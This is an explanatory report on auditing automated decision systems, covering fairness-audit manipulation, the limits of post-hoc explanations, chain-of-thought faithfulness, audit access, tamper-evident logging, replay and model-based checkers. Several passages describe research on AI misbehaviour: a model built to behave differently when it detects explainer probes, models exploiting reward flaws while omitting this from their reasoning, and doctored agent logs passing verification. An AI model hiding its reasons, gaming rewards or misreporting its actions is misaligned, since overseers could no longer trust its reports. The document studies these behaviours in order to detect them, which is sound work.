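*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness a company can always add after an audit. The applicants fall into two groups, of sizes s₀ and s₁, and group 0's approval rate is at least as high as group 1's. The company can widen the gap by approving people in group 0 whom it had refused and refusing people in group 1 whom it had approved. N is the number of decisions it could reverse in this way.

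The auditor checks at most B cases, and the company must keep its answers on those the same. Even if the auditor spends every check on one of the N people, the company can still reverse N − B decisions. Each reversal changes one group's approval rate by 1/s₀ or 1/s₁, which is at least 1/s_max, where s_max is the size of the larger group. The gap can therefore grow by at least

(N − B)/s_max

or by zero if B is larger than N. This is their Theorem 1.

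Suppose each group has 5,000 people and the company approves half of each, so the gap is zero. It could reverse 2,500 refusals in group 0 and 2,500 approvals in group 1, which makes N = 5,000. If the auditor checks 500 cases, the gap can rise to

(5,000 − 500)/5,000 = 0.9

If the auditor checks 250 refusals in group 0 and 250 approvals in group 1, the company can approve everyone else in group 0 and refuse everyone else in group 1. The approval rates are then 95% in group 0 and 5% in group 1.

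That is the best result the auditor can get, and it requires a sample in which everyone from one group was refused and everyone from the other approved. If the sample has to be balanced and show the true gap of zero, the gap can rise to 0.95. To limit the possible increase to five percentage points, the auditor would have to check 4,750 of the 10,000 cases if they were chosen ideally, and about 9,500 if they were chosen at random.

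### What would stop the company

The theorem shows what an audit certificate fails to rule out, but companies would rarely get away with so much. Counting approvals would easily expose a lender that approved 95% of one group and 5% of the other. Verma and colleagues tested actual models and found much smaller increases than the theorem allows. With logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on criminal-justice data, there was very little room for manipulation once the auditor checked more than about 50 cases.

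This result offers limited reassurance because the company doesn't need a flexible model to change its other answers after the audit. A few lines of ordinary software could look up the 500 audited cases, return the certified answers for those, and send all other cases to another model. Limits on the model family protect an auditor only if the auditor can verify that the whole system stays within those limits.

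The assumption that the company knows which cases will be audited is easier to remove. Suppose the auditor waits until applicants have received their decisions and then secretly draws 250 from each group at random. If the true gap is 90 percentage points, the sample will show it to within about four points. The company can't hide the gap by treating the audited cases well, because nobody had chosen them when it made the decisions. It would have to treat the groups alike throughout. If the list of decisions is complete and genuine, only sampling error remains, but that can still hide a small gap. With approval rates near 50%, the margin of error is almost nine points. The sample also covers only past decisions, so the auditor has to keep drawing new samples at times the company can't predict.

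Sometimes an auditor needs to submit test cases rather than wait for real ones. The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues hides from the company which cases count. The company answers a long list, and the auditor retrieves some of the answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without revealing which ones. With a list of 2,000 cases, half from each group, the company must alter ten answers instead of two to remove one percentage point of excess gap, plus more as a safety margin because it doesn't know which cases the auditor will pick. In experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the manipulation. It helped much less when one group was small. On a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, detection remained unlikely even when the auditor already knew the true answers to 50 of them.

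The auditor needs to know some of the answers beforehand, because the company could run the entire list of audit queries through a fairer model that it never uses on customers. The auditor can collect these answers through the public service, as an ordinary customer would, and check whether they match the ones the company gives in the audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) treats honesty as a separate question from fairness, since a company can be fair and still answer dishonestly. The auditor also has to decide how many mismatches to attribute to noise, such as the variation caused by batching.

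Before the auditor chooses any cases, the company can make a cryptographic commitment to a hash of its model's parameter file, which would reveal any later change to the file. This is practical, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies model versions by such hashes. If the company also proves that its live decisions come from the committed file, it can't reverse the other 4,500 decisions in the example, and the auditor's 500 cases again support an ordinary estimate of the gap. The commitment must also cover the thresholds, prompts and surrounding software, or the company could change those to alter decisions without changing the model.

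## Do explanations and access to a model's internals fill the gap?

Sampling and test queries compare a system's decisions with the right answers without examining how it reached them. If an auditor could see why the insurer's model refused a claim, a bad reason might reveal a fault even when the refusal looks ordinary. Software can produce such reasons for almost any model, but they are harder to interpret than they look.

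### How to compute an explanation after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is a calculation made after the decision that attributes parts of the output to parts of the input. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many altered copies of a claim and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original, and gives the fitted weights as the explanation.

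SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the insurer's model had only two inputs and refused any claim scoring above 45:

| Receipt | Policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Old | 10 |
| No | Old | 30 |
| Yes | New | 20 |
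| No | New | 80 |

A claimant with no receipt and a new policy scores 80, and the insurer refuses. The analyst picks a reference claim, here one with a receipt and an old policy, and asks what accounts for the 70 points between them. Changing the receipt first adds 20 points, and changing the policy then adds 50. In the other order, the policy adds 10 and the receipt 60. The Shapley value of each feature is its average contribution over the two orders:

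receipt: (20 + 60)/2 = 40
policy: (50 + 10)/2 = 30

The two values add up to 70. With more features, the analyst averages v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over every order, where S is the set of features changed before feature i and v(S) is the model's score once they are changed. Twenty features have 1,048,576 possible sets, so the software usually estimates the average from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

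A receipt would have lowered this claimant's score by 60, from 80 to 20, rather than by 40. With an older policy instead, the score would have been 30, and the insurer would have paid. Somebody who subtracts the policy's 30 from 80 would wrongly conclude that the insurer still wouldn't have paid, since 50 is above the threshold.

The explanation also depends on which reference claim the analyst chooses. If the analyst compares the claim with one that has a receipt and a new policy, the receipt gets 60 points and the policy gets none. Both explanations are correct for the same model and the same claim, but a claimant who received only one would probably not know that the other existed.

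Shapley values describe how much each input contributed to the model's score, so they can't show that a refusal was wrong. For one of the insurer's 200 wrongful refusals, they might attribute most of the score to the paperwork and the rest to the type of damage, and a handler could easily find that reasonable.

Explanations may be more useful when many are compared. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) computed heat maps showing which parts of each photograph an image classifier relied on, then grouped similar maps. One group showed that the classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. The insurer could similarly group the explanations for its 100,000 refusals a year, and a handler could read a few files from each group. If the 200 share an unusual pattern of contributions, they might form a small group.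 This method might well miss them, but it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular claim beforehand.

### Do the explanations describe the model?

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had encountered such disagreements. In a further study, people choosing between conflicting explanations mostly relied on rules of thumb, such as favouring a method they knew. A company could therefore pick the explanation it likes best.

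In a cruder test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its heat maps. An explanation of what the model had learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Some methods passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation barely changed. They still outlined the object in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would.

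Later work has cast doubt on the test, though not on the basic worry behind it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder and colleagues, 2023) showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the lower layers' activity in place, so even a good explanation may change little. A noisy method can then score higher than an informative one. Hedström and colleagues proposed fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). The test is still useful for catching explanations that ignore the model entirely, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

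A company can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and the common form of SHAP query a model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a system that decided real cases in criminal-justice data purely by race, but switched to a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature when it detected an artificial input. LIME then reported the irrelevant feature as the main reason for the decisions, while SHAP was harder to fool. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a defence that checks whether a model behaves differently on real and artificial inputs. It helps, but an auditor has to suspect the trick to use it.

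Explanations have a mathematical limit even when the company is honest and its software is well made. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably flexible models, a class of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the score. They recommend defining the question exactly and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, an auditor could check whether a receipt would have changed the decision by adding one to the claim and running it again.

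Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the trouble lies in particular definitions of v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Letoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) agree that standard SHAP can give a high score to a feature that has no bearing on a decision, and they propose a definition of v that avoids this. Their definition fixes a serious defect, but an auditor must still choose which question to ask before computing the scores.

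### When the model writes down its reasons

A language model that reviews claims can write out its reasoning before it recommends a refusal. This text is an output like any other, and the model may have relied on something it never wrote down, so an auditor can't assume the explanation is complete.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring gave full marks for wrong answers.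 The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These numbers depend heavily on the task. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) and found that models almost always revealed a hint if they had to reason through it to use it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used no planted hints. It measured how often models answered "yes" both to whether X was larger than Y and to whether Y was larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the same model that had left out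 three quarters of the hints.

Researchers have more recently tested whether a model's written reasoning is good enough to catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) found that a monitor that reads the reasoning does much better than one that sees only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning generally helps. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) told models to follow constraints such as avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 61.9% of its final answers but only 2.7% of its reasoning. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate disguise, but a model can still leave out a reason without disguising anything.

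The METR result is probably the most relevant to the insurer. If a refusal takes several steps of argument about the policy's wording, the written reasoning is likely to show them. But a model that reacts to an odd invoice layout could refuse the claim and write a sensible paragraph about missing evidence. An auditor can test for this by changing only the layout. All these figures describe particular models, nearly all from 2025 or earlier, so an insurer with a newer model would have to repeat the measurements on it.

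### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that organisations making decisions that seriously affect people should use models people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If explanations are right 90% of the time, a person who receives one can't tell whether it is among the 10% that are wrong.

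Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A program called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Its rules may seem unfair to young men, who can say so in court because they can see the rules.

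Reading a model can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in its accuracy figures. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a readable model to data on pneumonia patients and noticed that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Asthmatics in the data had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients could have died. Held-out patients would have shown the same pattern, so the faulty rule would have improved the model's test score.

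Rudin argues that readable models often lose no accuracy, at least on tables of meaningful features. The evidence since then mostly supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable models added up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. But an average over benchmarks is only partly reassuring, because losing even half a percentage point of accuracy would mean 5,000 more misclassified claims a year at the insurer.

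The case for readable models is much weaker with photographs, recordings and free text, where no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a large neural network. An insurer could have a network extract facts from the photographs and use a readable model for the decision, but the network could still misread the photographs. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found that people did not necessarily understand readable models better than opaque ones that came with explanations.

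A readable model would help the insurer, but only to a degree. Suppose it scores claims by adding points for 20 policy types, 50 kinds of damage and 30 sets of paperwork. Those 100 numbers determine the outcome for all 30,000 combinations, so an auditor can list every combination the system refuses without running any tests. Someone still has to notice if one of those refusals is wrong. A model that only adds points also can't give a combination extra weight beyond the points for each part. In the two-input example above, a missing receipt adds 20 points and a new policy adds 10, which together bring the score to 40, whereas the opaque model gave 80. If past fraud was concentrated in that combination, the simpler model would miss some of it.

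### What each kind of access can establish

Auditors disagree about how much access they need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum. Answers to queries are evidence about the finished system itself, whereas a training dataset, for example, is less conclusive about what that system does. The same black-box test works on any model and remains usable after the vendor retrains it. It also protects trade secrets and costs less, and the auditor can run it before anyone uses the system on real people.

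*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is compatible with Cen and Alur's position, although its title suggests otherwise. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor with the parameters can search for failures far more efficiently, trace a failure to its cause, and train the model a little further to bring out behaviour that ordinary queries rarely trigger. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the company's own test results.

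| Access | What an auditor can establish at the insurer | What the auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the system decides any claim the auditor submits | Why it decides that way, or what the vendor knew |
| White-box | Which calculations produced a score, and which small changes to a claim would alter it most | Whether the refusal was right, or who chose the threshold |
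| Organisational | What the training data contained, which tests the vendor ran, and who approved the results | How the present model will treat a new claim |

For the 200 refusals, the training data may be more useful than the parameters. Suppose the model learned from five million past claims, an average of 167 for each of the 30,000 combinations. An auditor can count how often each combination occurred and list those with fewer than ten examples, since the model had little data on them. If there are 2,000 such combinations and the system refuses a tenth of them, handlers can read those 200 artificial claims in 100 hours. Reading the refusals among all 30,000 would take 1,500 hours. The count will help only if the auditor's categories capture what makes the rare claims unusual.

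How much access an auditor needs depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the insurer complies, the auditor needs enough access to refute that, whereas an insurer that has to demonstrate compliance has a reason to open its files. Confidentiality is a weaker objection to access than companies sometimes suggest, because an auditor can work on the company's premises without taking a copy of the model. AI companies have begun to admit some outside evaluators on similar terms.

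### How much the neurons reveal

Access to a model's internals is useful only to the extent that the auditor can interpret them. A neuron in an artificial network is a small unit that adds up its inputs and passes on a number. Most researchers long believed that each neuron in a language model mixes several unrelated concepts, which would make it hopeless to label neurons one by one. They trained additional networks to separate the concepts, but this introduced new errors.

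Two results challenge that belief. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative values separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), from Anthropic, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

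If this holds for other models, an auditor could examine the network's own parts without relying on a second network to translate them. That would be progress, but knowing what a neuron does is still far from knowing why the insurer refused a claim. A decision can depend on thousands of neurons acting together, and the remaining tenth might matter most in unusual cases. Both results concern language models, and a network that scores claims from a table of numbers may be organised differently.

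### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to explain refusals since the 1970s. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a specific statement of the principal reasons. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no required number of reasons.

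The interpretation suggests ways to find the reasons for a scoring system's decision. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. If people who just qualified averaged 14 and 20, the main reason is credit history, with a shortfall of eight points. If all applicants averaged 22 and 21, the main reason is income, with a shortfall of 12. The regulator accepts either comparison. Shapley values also depend on this choice of reference.

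In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, covered lenders' use of the bureau's sample forms for adverse action notices. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. A July 2026 trade column, Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message, but this may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn 2022-03.

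The duty to give rejected applicants reasons comes from the act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* affects that duty. One of them, in force since 21 July, removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group even without intent to discriminate. Under the new rule, a statistical gap between groups carries much less weight. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court.

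### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

European law gives some people a right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86* of the AI Act, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require the deployer to disclose the model or compute a Shapley value. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This test is sensible, but it is more demanding than what the article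 spells out.

The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may therefore have limited effect alongside the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Austrian phone-contract case concerned that GDPR right.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that provisions not postponed apply from 2 August 2026, so the right appears to exist already. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a deployer could argue that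 no Annex III system counts as high-risk before December 2027.

The amended Article 111 generally applies the act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A lender's credit-scoring model is on the Annex III list, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms. The invented insurer's model probably isn't, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention deciding claims for damaged property. The 200 claimants would have to rely on the GDPR, which mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The insurer's refusals seem to qualify, since its reviewer reads a file only after the claimant appeals.

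## What is gained by recording and checking every decision?

Suppose an ombudsman establishes that one of the insurer's 200 refusals was wrong. The insurer can then search its records for similar claims, but only if it kept enough of each file. Complete records also let an auditor apply some tests to all one million decisions instead of a sample. Even complete and accurate records may not show whether a refusal was right.

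### What to store for one decision

If the insurer leaves an item out of the record, some later question has no answer.

| Stored item | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Input | Whether the claimant's receipt reached the model |
| Retrieved data | Whether the software looked up the right version of the policy |
| Prompt | Whether an instruction to the model caused the refusal |
| Model version | Whether the refusal came from the model that the auditor tested |
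| Settings | How much the answer could vary from one run to the next |
| Random seed | Whether a different answer on a rerun is due to chance |
| Output | Whether the insurer's own software changed the result afterwards |
| Threshold | Whether the claim would have passed under last month's limit |
| Human action | Whether a reviewer confirmed the refusal or never opened the file |
| Time | Which versions of everything else were in force |

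A conventional scoring model has no prompt and usually needs no seed. COSO's "bill of materials" for generative AI covers several of these items. The insurer should store copies of the data, because a link to a customer database will later show the customer's current address rather than the one the model received.

The human action is the hardest to record well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs typically cover inputs, outputs, versions and errors but contain too little about how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. An entry such as "refusal confirmed, 14:02" does not show whether the reviewer looked at the photographs.

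The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, objects that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Technical standards may fill the gap, but in September 2026 the international logging standard was still a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

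Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months won't always be enough. Logs kept for only six months would not cover the full year between annual audits, and *LLM Output Drift* (2025) points out that financial firms may have to reproduce a decision for examiners years later.

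None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The insurer's model is probably outside both groups.

### An unaltered record can still be false

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. The software described in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) does this with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and checks the entries in order until it reaches a mismatch. A chain of two entries, with invented fingerprints cut to three characters, might look like this:

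| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 1001, score 61, refused | H(start, entry 1) = 7c1 |
| 2 | Claim 1002, score 20, paid | H(7c1, entry 2) = e40 |

If an employee changes "refused" to "paid" in the first entry, its fingerprint becomes, say, 95b, which doesn't match the stored 7c1. If the employee replaces 7c1 as well, the second entry no longer matches its own stored fingerprint, which depends on 7c1. The employee could recompute both, so someone outside the insurer should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, e40. That copy would also expose the deletion of the second entry, which a check of the chain alone would miss because the first entry is a valid chain by itself. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own log, whose check accepts a list that somebody has cut short or emptied.

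A hash chain does not protect against an entry that was false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an AI coding agent. The program that runs such an agent also writes its log. The researchers made the program omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain verified all 28 logs. Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. In another agent program, run exactly as released, 19 of 28 logs lacked actions that the model had requested and the program had rejected.

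Reading the logs closely was a poor way to detect tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, a language model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the logs with a second set kept by separate software worked far better. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

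The insurer's bank records every payment, and the firm that prints its letters could record every refusal, so either could supply a second log. If the printer posted 100,000 refusal letters and the insurer's log contains 99,990 refusals, at least ten entries are missing. An auditor should match claim numbers in both directions, because the totals will still be equal if one entry is missing and another is invented.

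Zhao gives a similar invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The signature on the agent's log is valid and the log lists three emails, but the mail server recorded four. The fourth doesn't refute the claim, because a person may have sent it from the same account. One email that the agent demonstrably sent without approval would refute the claim, provided the approval records are complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email. The same applies if the insurer claims that a person reviews every appeal.

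### Running a decision again

To replay a decision, an auditor feeds the stored input to the stored model and compares the result with the log. This is easy with a conventional scoring model and its parameter file. A match is good evidence that the logged score came from the logged claim.

Batching makes language models harder to replay. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that a request's output stayed identical in only 52.59% of comparisons when the other requests in its batch changed. The effect on decisions may be much smaller. When 188 requests asked a model to call a software function, changing the batch altered two of the calls. Processing one request at a time didn't always make outputs repeatable. In one test on an Nvidia H100 chip, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which was enough for another token to overtake it.

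Qi and colleagues obtained identical outputs in all their tests by fixing the batch shape and switching off the software components that caused variation. One version of their method added less than 1% to the running time. However, the guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size. To replay a refusal from 2026 in 2029, the insurer would need its vendor to preserve all of these. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability "a tractable engineering problem", which seems right, although keeping old servers for three years would cost money.

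Storing the model's output and rerunning only the ordinary software around it takes less computation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this and reports how often a fresh run of the model agrees with the stored output. This would be enough for the insurer to check that its software applied the right threshold and sent the right letter.

Keeping an intact log, replaying a decision and explaining it are separate achievements. If the vendor has deleted the model, nobody can replay its decisions, even with an intact log. If the insurer replays the 200 wrongful refusals exactly, it gets the same 200 refusals, and the arithmetic behind them is no easier to interpret. But exact replay gives engineers a reliable starting point for experiments on a claim's file, because any difference in the result must come from what they changed.

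### Checking all million claims

Full-population testing means checking every recorded item instead of a sample. It works well for rules that a computer can apply to stored fields. The insurer can check that every payment above 10,000 has a second approval, that it paid no claim twice and that every appeal reached a reviewer. Suppose three payments in a year lack the required approval. A full check lists all three, while a random sample of 60 payments has about a 0.02% chance of including any of them.

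Such a check has no sampling risk, but non-sampling risk remains. It can't find a payment that is missing from the records. It will also miss a payment that somebody split into two of 6,000 to avoid the limit, unless the auditor thought to look for split payments.

The PCAOB amended two American audit standards to cover this kind of testing more explicitly, effective for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a test of individual items flags some for investigation, the auditor must determine whether they indicate errors in the accounts or deficient controls, and may group items with a common cause, such as exchange-rate differences. The auditor must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside and passed on to the auditor.

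Some commenters asked whether checking every item and flagging none provides sufficient evidence. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) records that the Board declined to give a general answer. An auditor who has matched every invoiced quantity to a shipped quantity may still need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts from external sources. The amendments don't require auditors to test every item, and they concern company accounts, so they don't require anyone to check whether the insurer's refusals are right.

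Enthusiasts expect full-population testing, which checks every transaction, to replace much of today's sampling. In an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, Ashwathama Rajendran predicts that testing 25 transactions will soon seem as dated as sending a fax. But he advises against starting with tasks that depend on subjective judgment, which "still belong to humans". Deciding whether an insurer was right to refuse a claim is often such a task, because the answer depends on the policy's wording and on what happened to the claimant's property, and can't be looked up in a database.

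Handlers could supply reference answers for every claim. At half an hour per file, a million claims would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 full-time staff, which would defeat the purpose of buying the model. Rereading only the 100,000 refusals would take about 30 staff, which is expensive but conceivable, and would find all 200 wrongful refusals if the handlers recognised them.

### Ten thousand alarms

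The insurer could instead have a second model check every decision and send only the suspicious ones to a handler. Suppose this checker flags 99% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones. Over a year it would produce

real faults: 200 × 0.99 = 198
false alarms: 999,800 × 0.01 = 9,998

Only 198 of the 10,196 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. The checker correctly classifies 99% of right decisions and 99% of wrong ones, but right decisions are so much more common that false alarms outnumber real ones by 50 to 1.

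Reading all the flagged files would be a good use of the handlers' time. It takes about 5,100 hours and turns up 198 wrongful refusals, whereas 10,000 random files would contain two on average. But a handler who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may also dismiss the next flagged file, even if it contains a wrongful refusal. Mixing in some files with known errors would show whether handlers are still paying attention.

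The insurer can also reduce false alarms by running the checker only on refusals. It then gets 998 false alarms and the same 198 real ones, so about one alarm in six is real and reading them takes 600 hours. The checker would miss any claims that the system wrongly paid, but the insurer, not a claimant, loses money on those.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 constructed claims for cars, property and health. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with about 97% for claims experts on a sample. A checker that was right about 80% of both good and bad refusals would raise about 20,000 alarms on the insurer's refusals, of which 160 would be real. Routine claims may well be easier than the benchmark's, and newer models may do better. But even the experts would have a false-alarm rate of about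 3% if they were equally accurate on good and bad refusals.

*InsClaimBench* also shows why a checker should examine the grounds for a decision as well as its outcome. The most accurate model judged 95% of individual rules correctly, such as whether the claimant disclosed a fact. But because each case involved about 23 rules, no model got every applicable rule right in more than 37% of cases. Some of the correct payments therefore rested on mistaken findings.

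### Models that check other models

Most measurements of model checkers compare their verdicts with those of human experts, and much of this work is in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement depends heavily on the choice of reference answer. One model agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from documents, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. On those harder tasks, physicians agreed with one another little better than the models agreed with them, so some of the disagreement comes from the medical questions themselves rather than from the models.

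Agreement can also be much worse. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and specialists ranked the same AI systems by the quality of their answers. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists'. A jury of several models did hardly better, with a correlation of −0.067, although the models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best.

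A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The design-effect formula for clustered files applies here too, with models in place of files:

9/[1 + (9 − 1) × 0.391] ≈ 2.2

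The nine models therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. Many of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, and several of the models are now old. But newer models may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

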